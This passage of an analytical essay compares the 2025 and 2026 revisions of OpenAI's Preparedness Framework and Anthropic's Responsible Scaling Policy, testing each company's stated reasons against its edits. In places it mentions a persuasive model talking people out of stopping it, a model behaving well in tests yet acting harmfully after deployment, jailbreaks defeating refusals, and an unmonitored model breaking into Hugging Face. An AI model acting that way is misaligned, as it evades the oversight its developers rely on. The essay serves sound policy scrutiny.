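| Measurable | Difficult, since a small trial may not predict effects on a country | Difficult for the same reason |
| Severe | Doubtful, since most election upsets don't kill thousands | Yes, if someone used it to control a government |
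| Net new | Yes, because gifted persuaders exist but cost far more | Yes, because no person can do this |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Doubtful, since voters can reverse many decisions | Probably, since the people persuaded may not want to reverse it |

Several of these cells could be filled in differently, but it is hard to exclude Critical persuasion without relying on measurability or doubting that such a model could exist. The last cell follows an argument by thezvi, who thought "instantaneous or irremediable" was the only technical ground for the exclusion. He replied that a sufficiently persuasive model could talk people out of stopping it, or convince them that it wasn't especially persuasive, and he thought this problem would start well below the Critical level.

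OpenAI could have dropped the lower risk levels for persuasion and kept Critical. If the problem was measurement, it could have made persuasion a research category, as it did with other capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. The stated reason supports one of these narrower edits, so it only partly explains why OpenAI removed persuasion.

### The case for removing it, and the critics

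One of the better defenses of the removal came from an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn (2025) spoke to for their Fortune article, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through the terms of service. He added that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than helping with a chemical attack. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also wrote that the removal "seems right", though he was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception.

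The argument about measurement is fairly strong, because the beta only sketched tests of persuasion, such as whether a model could raise donations or get employees to copy the model's weights. These were templates with the results left blank. However, OpenAI didn't make this argument in April 2025, and the argument supports doing more research rather than removing persuasion from the framework.

The critics quoted by Goldman and Kahn objected on different grounds. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, argued that persuasion may be existentially dangerous to particular people, including children and those living under authoritarian governments. Much of the harm she describes would fall below OpenAI's threshold, so she is mainly disputing the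 threshold. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were deprioritizing risks just as their models approached them. Her concern would be a reason for suspicion if OpenAI's unpublished tests had shown persuasion close to High, but neither version contains such results.

### Where the persuasion commitments went

OpenAI says that it will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may well reduce harm. But the beta committed OpenAI to testing how persuasive a model was and withholding it if the risk stayed above medium. One of the beta's two worked examples covered this case and included extra security to keep foreign disinformation groups from stealing the model. OpenAI's account doesn't describe a release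 threshold in any of the three measures, so that commitment is better described as removed than relocated.

Two smaller parts of the persuasion category remain in version 2. The beta included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) in that category. Version 2 lists deception under a research category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering under Long-range Autonomy. Neither the changelog nor the announcement connects these entries to the old persuasion category.

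Anyone following the rest of the commitment also has to track the Model Spec. Version 2 links to two editions of it, one from February 2025 in the passage on persuasion and one from May 2024 in the changelog. OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One of these values, human agency, might cover manipulation, but a reader would have to compare the editions to learn what happened to the rule on political views.

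A related risk reappeared in May 2026 in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The definition mentions election interference and influence operations, so it overlaps with the High level for persuasion in the beta. The section on risk tiers sets three tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, although OpenAI refers to "this risk tier". OpenAI gives manipulation only a paragraph, in which it calls its approach exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

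OpenAI wrote the document to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and the document's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A risk can easily meet that definition but not the threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) says remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The document therefore should not be read as an admission that OpenAI was wrong in 2025. The preference for monitoring is also consistent with the company's position in April 2025.

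The new document weakens one possible defense, that manipulation is too vague to belong in a safety framework. OpenAI included manipulation there while acknowledging that it couldn't yet measure the risk well, and it could have done something similar in version 2.

### Severe risks that lost their thresholds

OpenAI also weakened some commitments on other risks it considered severe. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could survive and replicate in the wild with minimal instruction, and OpenAI couldn't develop it further until mitigations reduced the risk. In version 2, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is a research category. If a model gains this ability, OpenAI plans to turn the research category into a tracked category, which would then need a threshold.

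OpenAI's reason is that the threat model isn't "sufficiently mature", which is unrelated to severity. That is a fair reason to do more research, but OpenAI could have kept the provisional threshold while it worked on a better one. The beta had called all its thresholds from medium upwards speculative and still attached consequences to them. thezvi objected that needing more research to quantify a risk doesn't remove the risk.

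The thresholds for AI research also rose. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could do such research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a twofold gain in computing efficiency. Version 2 requires a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that pace, a new generation of models might take four weeks, so thezvi calculated that at least three could arrive before OpenAI confirmed that a model had met the second test, though he acknowledged that this test was only a backstop to the first. OpenAI explains why it separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy, but not why it raised the thresholds.

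OpenAI cites secrecy and physical barriers, such as access to fissile material, as reasons for demoting nuclear and radiological threats. These reasons fit nuclear weapons well. But OpenAI calls radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk and doesn't explain why it couldn't keep a threshold for them. thezvi accepted the demotion because he considered biological threats by far the largest of the four.

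Version 2 made the biological thresholds stricter in one way and looser in another. It compares a model's help with that of tools available in 2021, so the standard won't weaken as later AI tools spread. However, a model that let anyone create a known threat used to be Critical and is now only High. This follows from OpenAI's new definitions, because such a model would amplify an existing danger without creating a new kind.

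The definitions don't fully explain a second edit. In the beta, helping an expert develop any novel threat counted as High. Version 2 covers such help only if the threat is highly dangerous, and then it counts as Critical. A weak novel threat might not cause severe harm itself, but OpenAI had included it as an early sign that catastrophic ones were coming, so a focus on severe risks is a poor reason to drop it.

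OpenAI also dropped its process for finding "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions this. thezvi considered the removal a serious loss because the new criteria cover only dangers that OpenAI can already describe. Stein-Perlman welcomed it because he thought that the category had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

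### Risk levels and the deployment rule

OpenAI's reason for removing the low and medium levels holds. Although "medium" appeared in the beta's main rule about deployment, it only named the highest score below the High threshold, and nothing happened when a model moved from low to medium. The public does lose some information. OpenAI had argued in the beta that gradations would help it get ahead of growing threats, and thezvi regretted losing a scale on which outsiders could place a model.

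The change to the deployment rule was smaller than Goldman and Kahn's account makes it sound. They reported that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model with more than medium risk, and would now consider releasing high-risk ones. But the old ceiling applied after mitigation, so a model that was High without safeguards could already be released if they brought its score down, and the beta suggested that limiting access to trusted parties might be enough. For this reason, thezvi called the edit "not a functional change", although he also saw it as a large retreat on commitments.

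The biggest change was in how OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, it reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Stein-Perlman considered this totally inadequate, because a model can refuse every question in a test and still answer after a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around its refusals). OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately and compiles the results in a Safeguards Report. In the changelog, OpenAI admits that the old approach was flawed, which explains why it changed the method.

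The stated reason doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the maximum level of remaining risk, since it could have kept one and measured the risk in a better way. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI chooses the measure of success for each one. The announcement describes this as a stronger requirement. It is more detailed, with long tables of possible safeguards and tests, but OpenAI calls these illustrative and doesn't say how confident it has to be that the safeguards are sufficient. Stein-Perlman pointed out that "sufficiently" minimizing the risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability, so the phrase does little to define what is required.

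### The exception for rivals' systems

Version 2 lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to prove that it is. The announcement includes all of these conditions except the duty to share information.

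OpenAI's stated reason is that a rival's system may already have raised the risk to everyone and left OpenAI's safeguards with less to prevent, and the edit fits that reason. The edit is also narrower than Anthropic's footnote of October 2024, which could apply before the rival had passed a threshold. It has no explicit end date, but if the rival improved its safeguards, OpenAI would have to keep its own stronger than the rival's.

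However, the changelog describes the exception as a way to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", although the beta had no such exception to clarify. The announcement and the changelog also mention only a rival releasing a system, while the clause applies if a rival will "develop or release" one. Under a separate instruction in version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That instruction has none of the four conditions, so a rival's conduct might influence a decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it.

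Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune they saw a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought the clause was good because promising to admit a reduction publicly is better than making one quietly. thezvi also liked the incentives but wanted OpenAI to name the other lab. He worried that two companies could each claim to be the more careful one, and suggested that a trusted third party decide.

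### Fine-tuned models and Adler's objection

Two clauses are relevant to Adler's objection that OpenAI no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions fine-tuning.

One change concerns how OpenAI tests a model. In the beta, OpenAI promised to evaluate versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place, which shows what a determined attacker might get out of the model. Version 2 still requires testing a version that almost never refuses, but it says that testing should depend on the access OpenAI expects to give, and it mentions fine-tuning only as an example for when OpenAI releases the weights. Adler's objection is therefore largely right, though "no longer requires" is slightly too strong for models whose weights are released.

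According to the nearest changelog entry, tests should approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". This makes sense for a model that people can use only through OpenAI's service and can't fine-tune. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them freely. OpenAI requires its stronger security controls only for models that reach High, so testing that assumes no fine-tuning could miss a model whose weights need those controls.

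The other clause is footnote 6, which concerns models OpenAI itself derives from earlier ones. If the original was below High, a fine-tuned, distilled or compressed version will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have grown significantly. The main text covers updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI might need to test a model to discover one.

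OpenAI also dropped a related promise about when it would test. The beta required testing before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 requires it before deployment, plus a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest a severe risk. In the announcement, OpenAI says it built automated evaluations "to support more frequent testing", because models could now improve without major new training runs. That is a good reason to add tests, but it can't explain dropping the required ones during training. This edit is therefore "contradicted", even if OpenAI tests more often in practice than the text requires.

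### Outside checks and internal governance

In the beta, OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties "will" audit its evaluations and related mitigations, and that it would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to models for testing. Under version 2, OpenAI works with third parties if it decides that a deployment warrants this and suitable testing is available. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinions. Version 2 has no general commitment to government access. None of these changes appear in the changelog, although its last item is headed "Clarify the governance process".

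Stein-Perlman called the new wording on outside review "weaker but more honest", because he believed OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. He said the same about testing fine-tuned versions and searching for unknown unknowns. If he is right, OpenAI removed or narrowed three promises it hadn't been keeping. OpenAI didn't mention any of these edits in its account of the revision. Experience might have been a good reason for them, since some of the promises may have been impractical, but to give that reason OpenAI would have had to admit that it hadn't followed its own framework. Anthropic made that admission about several clauses of its own policy in October 2024. Stein-Perlman's claim would need checking against OpenAI's reports on the models it released under the beta framework.

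OpenAI disclosed that it would "deprioritize" safety drills in favor of continuous red-teaming. That understates the change, because the body of version 2 includes no drills. The stated reason also doesn't address the drills' purpose in the beta, which was to have staff practice responding to an emergency and to test how that response held up under pressure from the company's business and culture. Red-teaming shows whether a safeguard works, but not whether managers would act sensibly if it failed.

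The beta also assigned much of the work to a dedicated Preparedness team, which had to send a monthly report to the company's leaders and board. Version 2 doesn't mention the team or the report. OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). That would have conflicted with the beta but apparently broke no promise in version 2.

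OpenAI also dropped a clause that would have been useful for testing its reasons. Under the beta, a team proposing a change to the framework had to write a case for it, summarizing the evidence for and against. Version 2 requires only that the Safety Advisory Group review a proposed change and make a recommendation. OpenAI didn't promise to publish the written cases, but if its staff wrote one for the April 2025 revision, it would be much better evidence of why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework than a single paragraph in the new text.

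### What became stronger

The most important improvement concerns models that might act against their developer's intentions. The beta had one sentence on this, which required reliable evidence that a Critical model wouldn't start Critical-level tasks unless told to. Version 2 covers significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. Stein-Perlman thought this was much better than the old text, though he found some of the proposed safeguards inadequate. For example, a model could behave well in every test but still, on rare occasions, take a harmful action after deployment.

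He also noted that only cyber capability clearly triggers these safeguards. High ability in AI self-improvement requires stronger security but no protection against misalignment. Any such trigger depends on OpenAI estimating the model's abilities correctly. According to The Next Web, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 because the company had underestimated what it could do.

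Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions misalignment. OpenAI had no obvious reason to hide its clearest improvement, so at least some of the omissions probably come from careless or hurried summarizing.

The edit to the Critical cyber threshold is another unannounced improvement. One of the beta's two definitions required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever do. Version 2 changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The difference became important in September 2026, although thezvi had thought the cyber thresholds were essentially unchanged. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model called Astra as the company's first at the Critical level because it could find and exploit such flaws across many well-protected systems. That description closely fits the 2025 wording but would not clearly have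 met the beta's stricter definition.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI gave two main reasons for the rewrite it announced on 18 August 2026: its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, and much of the text dated from 2023. Version 2 apparently remains in force. On 1 September, the post on Astra still linked to the April 2025 announcement for the Preparedness Framework. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework" for the safety documentation it wanted before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It is unclear whether this will be the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

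The reason about thresholds is convincing, and OpenAI had anticipated it. Version 2 contains no safeguards for Critical models and says that OpenAI will halt their further development until it has specified some. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and confirmed the designation on 1 September, before it had updated version 2. This didn't break a promise, because OpenAI had only said that it expected to update the framework in time. The post on Astra has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so readers who consult only the framework won't find them.

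The age of the text is a less complete reason, because only some passages date from 2023. These include one of the two definitions of Critical cyber capability and the rule that OpenAI's leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group. The five criteria, the deployment rule, the exception for rivals and the wording on third-party testing all date from April 2025. If the next version changes those, OpenAI will need to explain what went wrong with them in sixteen months.

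We can also check whether OpenAI's new practices become commitments. The Next Web reported that OpenAI now requires monitoring of every token (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) during reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and it uses about 20% more computing power. If the reason for the rewrite is that models are crossing the thresholds, the new text should make these measures firm requirements and set a standard for Critical models. That reason would not explain weaker safeguards for models at High or a further reduction in outside testing.

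## Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite: a long explanation without a redline

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the RSP with version 3.0. Its 2024 promise to record any differences in a changelog was still in force, but the changelog entry for version 3.0 is only two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement post for "a summary of changes and the thinking behind them". In the post, Anthropic offers to discuss only "some of the thinking behind the changes". Neither the entry nor the post lists the differences, and Anthropic published no redline.

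The rest of the official account is in the new policy. Its introduction gives a reason for the main change, and a short appendix explains why Anthropic stopped defining future AI Safety Levels. Zhu traced 86 material changes between the two versions and found that the account fully identifies 28 of them.

### The argument in the announcement post

Anthropic begins its explanation with what it had hoped for in 2023, when it introduced the RSP. It wanted to push its own staff to build safeguards faster by tying them to launches, and it wanted other companies to adopt similar policies. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic hoped to have evidence that would persuade governments and competitors to act too. It also hoped that by the time models needed safeguards too demanding for one company, governments would be ready to help coordinate them.

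Anthropic says the first two hopes largely came true. To meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, it built increasingly accurate classifiers to block dangerous content. It activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and found the cost reasonable. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". That is right for OpenAI, which took three months, but generous for Google DeepMind. Zhu dates Google DeepMind's first framework to May 2024, eight months after the RSP.

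The hoped-for consensus about risk mostly failed to form, because the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

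Government action was also slow, and Anthropic says that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Meanwhile, its models were approaching levels at which the old policy might demand safeguards that no company could provide alone. As an example, Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights. The report describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible". SL5 aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions.

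Anthropic presents these as one combined problem. Ambiguous evidence weakens the public case, which makes government action less likely. Without that action, Anthropic would have to meet the higher standards alone, and it might not be able to. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy, so it chose to restructure the RSP before reaching those levels.

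The argument is coherent, but ambiguity supports it less than the length of the discussion suggests. Version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as past a threshold when the results were ambiguous, and Anthropic writes that it did so. The rule therefore seems to have worked inside the company, while the attempt to persuade others failed. That failure is a reason to change how Anthropic argues for regulation, but not what it does with a dangerous model. The new thresholds aren't obviously clearer, either. One applies when it is "plausible" that an AI system could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

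### A different reason in the policy itself

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic says a "collective action problem" drove the change. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

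The announcement covers what one company can't achieve alone, but it leaves out this argument about what might happen if one company held back. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, call this collective action problem the company's main justification.

The two reasons would also lead to different edits. If some safeguards are impossible for one company to provide, Anthropic would drop only its promises about those. If the worry is that competitors would overtake a company that paused, Anthropic would make pausing depend on what competitors do, even for safeguards it can provide. The table lists a selection of the edits, with the same four labels as before.

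| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause training until ASL-3 security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Partly explained |
| Withdraw a model or delete its weights if interim measures fail | Removed | The same | Partly explained |
| At least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research | Security near RAND's SL4 is a recommendation to the industry | One company may be unable to meet the highest standards | Partly explained |
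| Future safeguards come in AI Safety Levels | Developers should make "a strong argument" for safety | Lists of controls are "overly rigid" | Explained |
| Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports every three to six months | An earlier report proved useful | Explained |
| Safeguards are conditions for training and deployment | Roadmap goals are not "hard commitments" | Ambitious goals spur progress | Partly explained |
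| Thresholds cover radiological and nuclear weapons | Weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones | None | Unexplained |
| Keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Removed | None | Unexplained |
| Automating an entry-level researcher's job is a threshold | Removed | None | Unexplained |
| Test fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute | No numerical trigger | None | Unexplained |
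| Plan independent audits of security | A compliance document covers them in less detail | None | Unexplained |

### The pause commitment

Version 2.2 kept the 2024 rules for what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, including withdrawing the model or deleting its weights if interim measures failed. Anthropic also promised not to train a model of equal or greater capability: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Version 3.0 contains none of these clauses. It also drops the opening description of the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

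The claim that some safeguards are impossible for one company doesn't explain this edit. The only pause that version 2.2 spelled out was for ASL-3, which Anthropic had already implemented at a cost it considered reasonable. Anthropic could have kept that pause without extending it to ASL-4. In version 3.0, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. But the policy no longer states what happens if Anthropic fails to do so, and Williams and Freund find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause.

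Competition is a better explanation, because a company that fears being overtaken has reason to avoid any pause. However, version 2.2 already addressed competitors with weaker safeguards in the 2024 footnote (by then numbered 17). Anthropic could have made a narrower edit by keeping the pause and relying on that footnote, and it doesn't discuss in its official account why that wasn't enough.

Whether Anthropic fully disclosed the removal is also debatable. The announcement doesn't contain the word "pause", but Zhu counts the removal as fully announced, citing Anthropic's statement that it will adopt "more realistic unilateral commitments". This is defensible for the pause, since the policy's introduction explains why pausing alone could backfire, but it seems too generous for the promise to delete weights. Zhu first coded that change as only partly announced, which looks like the better decision,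 because a reader of Anthropic's account wouldn't learn that it had ever made such a promise.

### The conditions for delay in Appendix A

Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations, which Appendix A describes. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that meet the 2024 definition of dramatically accelerating AI research.

In one situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor is close. Anthropic will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other, there is "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or nearly has such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its overall risk reduction at least matches theirs.

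These conditions leave out the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That omission follows from the collective action argument, but the argument doesn't explain why Anthropic limited both conditions to models that speed up research. A model that could help people make biological weapons but fell short of "highly capable" would never trigger a delay under Appendix A, even if Anthropic were far enough ahead to wait without losing its lead.

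The effect of uncertainty has also reversed. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards if it couldn't tell whether a model was dangerous, but under Appendix A it has no duty to delay if it can't tell what its competitors are doing. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether a situation applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

Appendix A has one more commitment, to make a "significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if Anthropic could do so at similar or lower cost. This doesn't necessarily require a delay. Williams and Freund think it supports a race to the top and hope other companies will copy it. The announcement mentions nothing in Appendix A, so Anthropic didn't publicize some of the firmest promises left in the policy.

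### Security against states

Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerated AI research. This level of security was meant to prevent "state-level adversaries" from stealing model weights. Anthropic also expected to require ASL-4 for a model that substantially helped a moderately resourced state weapons programme. In version 3.0, security of this kind appears only in the recommendations for the industry, where Anthropic describes it as roughly equivalent to RAND's SL4.

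Anthropic's evidence that one company can't meet the higher standards concerns SL5, so it doesn't show that SL4, a less demanding level, is unachievable. If SL5 is impossible, that is a good reason not to promise it, and version 2.2 did warn that research-accelerating models might need more than ASL-4. But Anthropic also wrote in version 2.2 that its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It had barely defined ASL-4 at that point, and may have learned over the next nine months how hard such protection would be. The official account neither mentions the earlier statement nor explains what changed.

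The new policy does assign Anthropic other work at these thresholds. For novel biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic will extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models and advise policymakers on early detection. For automated research, it will fund ambitious security projects, record all critical development activity and use AI to search the records for signs of trouble. A reader can check whether Anthropic does these things, but none of them guarantees a particular level of protection against a state.

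### The Roadmap and the Risk Reports

Anthropic says the Frontier Safety Roadmap builds on a success of the old policy, which forced the company to make progress on safeguards. Its example is the classifiers it developed "in order to comply" with the ASL-3 standard. But under the old policy, Anthropic had to meet that standard before deploying the model, while missing a Roadmap goal does not prevent it from doing anything. The success Anthropic cites would have supported a binding target at least as well as a nonbinding one.

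One possible reply is that fear of embarrassment was always the main thing holding Anthropic to its commitments. The Roadmap relies on that fear, since Williams and Freund report that Anthropic says falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company. Anthropic also promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't reach it. Some goals are specific enough to make failure visible. For example, Anthropic wants its internal testing to find more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Launching "moonshot" security projects is an easier goal, because the projects don't have to succeed. Williams and Freund point out that the Roadmap is still more concrete than the old promises about ASL-4.

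The Risk Reports fit their stated reason well. Anthropic had found it useful to write up its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and extended the practice. The new reports cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant additional risks. In each report, Anthropic must say whether the benefits justify the risks. If it decides to proceed largely because other companies' models already pose the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report.

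The operative clause requires outside review of these reports only if a report covers a highly capable model and is also "significantly redacted", as determined by Anthropic's own leaders or the Trust. The table of company plans is easy to misread as a broader requirement, because it lists review by at least one outsider among Anthropic's measures for models that automate research. A footnote describes that column as only an overview. The announcement refers to the conditions for review only as "certain circumstances".

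### Changes the account never identifies

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that "require significant investigation" and might need more than ASL-2 safeguards. The list had one entry, cyber operations. Anthropic committed to consulting experts, testing its models for this capability before or after deployment, and documenting any important results. Version 3.0 has no such list and no cyber threshold. Zhu found no mention of this removal in the account.

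This was the second time Anthropic had weakened its requirements for cyberattack capability without mentioning the change. The first was in 2024, when it replaced an ASL-3 requirement with the ongoing assessment.

Williams and Freund note that the new RSP also doesn't explain why it drops radiological and nuclear weapons. They suggest that Anthropic may now consider all of these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That is plausible, but they are guessing as outsiders, and Anthropic could have given its reason in one sentence.

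The commitment on security audits is harder to trace. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to plan audits of its security programme and share the findings with management. It expected these to include independent checks of its risk assessments, an audit of a sample of its controls, and tests by renowned expert red-teamers. Zhu found the closest remaining text in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which says the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That passage keeps independent review but doesn't mention the sampling, the renowned experts or the report to management. The announcement mentions the framework only as a way of meeting transparency laws, so it gives readers no reason to look there for the audits.

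Version 3.0 no longer includes the text of the ASL-3 Security Standard, which contained the audits. They arguably also survive in the RSP, because Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections. But Anthropic now describes the security part as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and says that specifics may change. The list of attackers it had to defend against is gone, as is the expectation that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Williams and Freund are probably right that Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections, but readers of the policy now have much less to check them against.

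Anthropic also deleted a threshold for AI research. Under version 2.2, a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher needed ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Only the higher threshold remains, and it no longer includes the estimate of a thousandfold rise in effective compute over a year. The new threshold for sabotage covers some of the same danger, but it only requires Anthropic to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk.

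The rewrite also removes the trigger for full testing, which was a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Zhu treats the schedule for Risk Reports as a weaker counterpart to that trigger, and notes that the announcement gives the new schedule without mentioning the old trigger. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a further analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable", but the policy sets no numerical threshold for this.

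Some shorter clauses have no counterpart in version 3.0, or only a weaker one:

- Anthropic had promised to prepare procedures for pausing training, for incidents involving its model weights and for severe jailbreaks, and to practise them. The compliance document mentions practice exercises for incidents, but the passage Zhu quotes doesn't mention pauses.
- It had promised to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 safeguards. It added this promise in 2024 without listing it in the changelog, and dropped it just as quietly.
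- It had promised to publish its plans for future assessments and safeguards. The Roadmap replaces the plans for safeguards, but not those for assessments.
- It had to tell the board and the Trust about a decision to deploy before going ahead. It now informs them promptly after approving a Risk Report, which needn't coincide with a release.

Before reporting any of these as removed altogether, a reader should check the full compliance document.

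Anthropic's announcement also left out improvements. Staff who report a breach of the policy can now choose between at least two recipients, and the board hears each quarter about every such report, even those that prove unfounded. Most employees can read the full Risk Reports, whereas version 2.2 entitled them only to summaries of the earlier reports. Leaving out these improvements makes it less likely that Anthropic chose its omissions only to hide bad news.

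### The reason Anthropic left out

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, published his own detailed account of the revision. According to Williams and Freund, he calls the move away from unilateral commitments to pause the "biggest change", which is much plainer than the announcement. But he also describes those commitments as "implied", which understates the old text. It explicitly promised to pause training until ASL-3 security was in place, though the general promise to pause at higher levels was perhaps only implied.

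Karnofsky and the official account agree on several points. He too considers SL5 impossible at present and doesn't expect sufficient regulation. Their descriptions of ASL-3 differ somewhat but are compatible. Anthropic emphasises that it was feasible at a reasonable cost, while Karnofsky stresses how much effort it took.

Williams and Freund also report a justification that appears in neither the announcement nor the new policy. The old RSP gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The company's public statements could therefore have been misleading about the risk.

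This reason explains more of the rewrite than either of the official ones. If burdensome consequences distort the assessment of risk, a developer should separate the assessment from the consequences. Version 3.0 does this by requiring Risk Reports that describe the danger without automatically restricting the model. The same reason also explains why Anthropic removed the pause even for safeguards it could already provide, and why it didn't simply rely on footnote 17. As Williams and Freund argue, a company using that footnote would be tempted to claim that its own model added little risk even when that wasn't true.

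The reason is awkward for a company to give, which makes it somewhat more believable, but outsiders can't easily test it. Anthropic did apply ASL-3 in 2025 without proof that its models needed it, so the incentive evidently didn't prevail then. But those safeguards were affordable and nearly ready, and the pressure would presumably have been stronger at ASL-4. The result for the pause remains "partly explained" because a personal account isn't part of what Anthropic told the public as a company.

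### Whether the old promise was ever binding

Williams and Freund at first disliked the update, mainly because it dropped the pause, but became more positive as they studied it. But they think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have attracted public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk while defending deployment would get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding comparable transparency.

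They reach their more positive view by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and openly explained why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. This preference depends on their belief that Anthropic was already unlikely to pause. Someone who thought the chance of a pause was one in three, for example, would see a much greater loss in dropping the promise. The preference also depends on how open the explanation was, and Anthropic was more open about its aims than about its clauses.

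They also argue that if collective action is the core problem, as Anthropic says, the company should be pushing harder for regulation. Footnote 17 had required Anthropic to "invest significantly" in making the case for regulation to the US government if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor. In version 3.0, Anthropic will "strive to advance" its recommendations, partly through policy advocacy. It must describe that advocacy in a Risk Report if it proceeds partly because of the danger other companies already pose. The new promise applies all the time, but it is weaker than footnote 17 when Anthropic lowers its safeguards because of a competitor.

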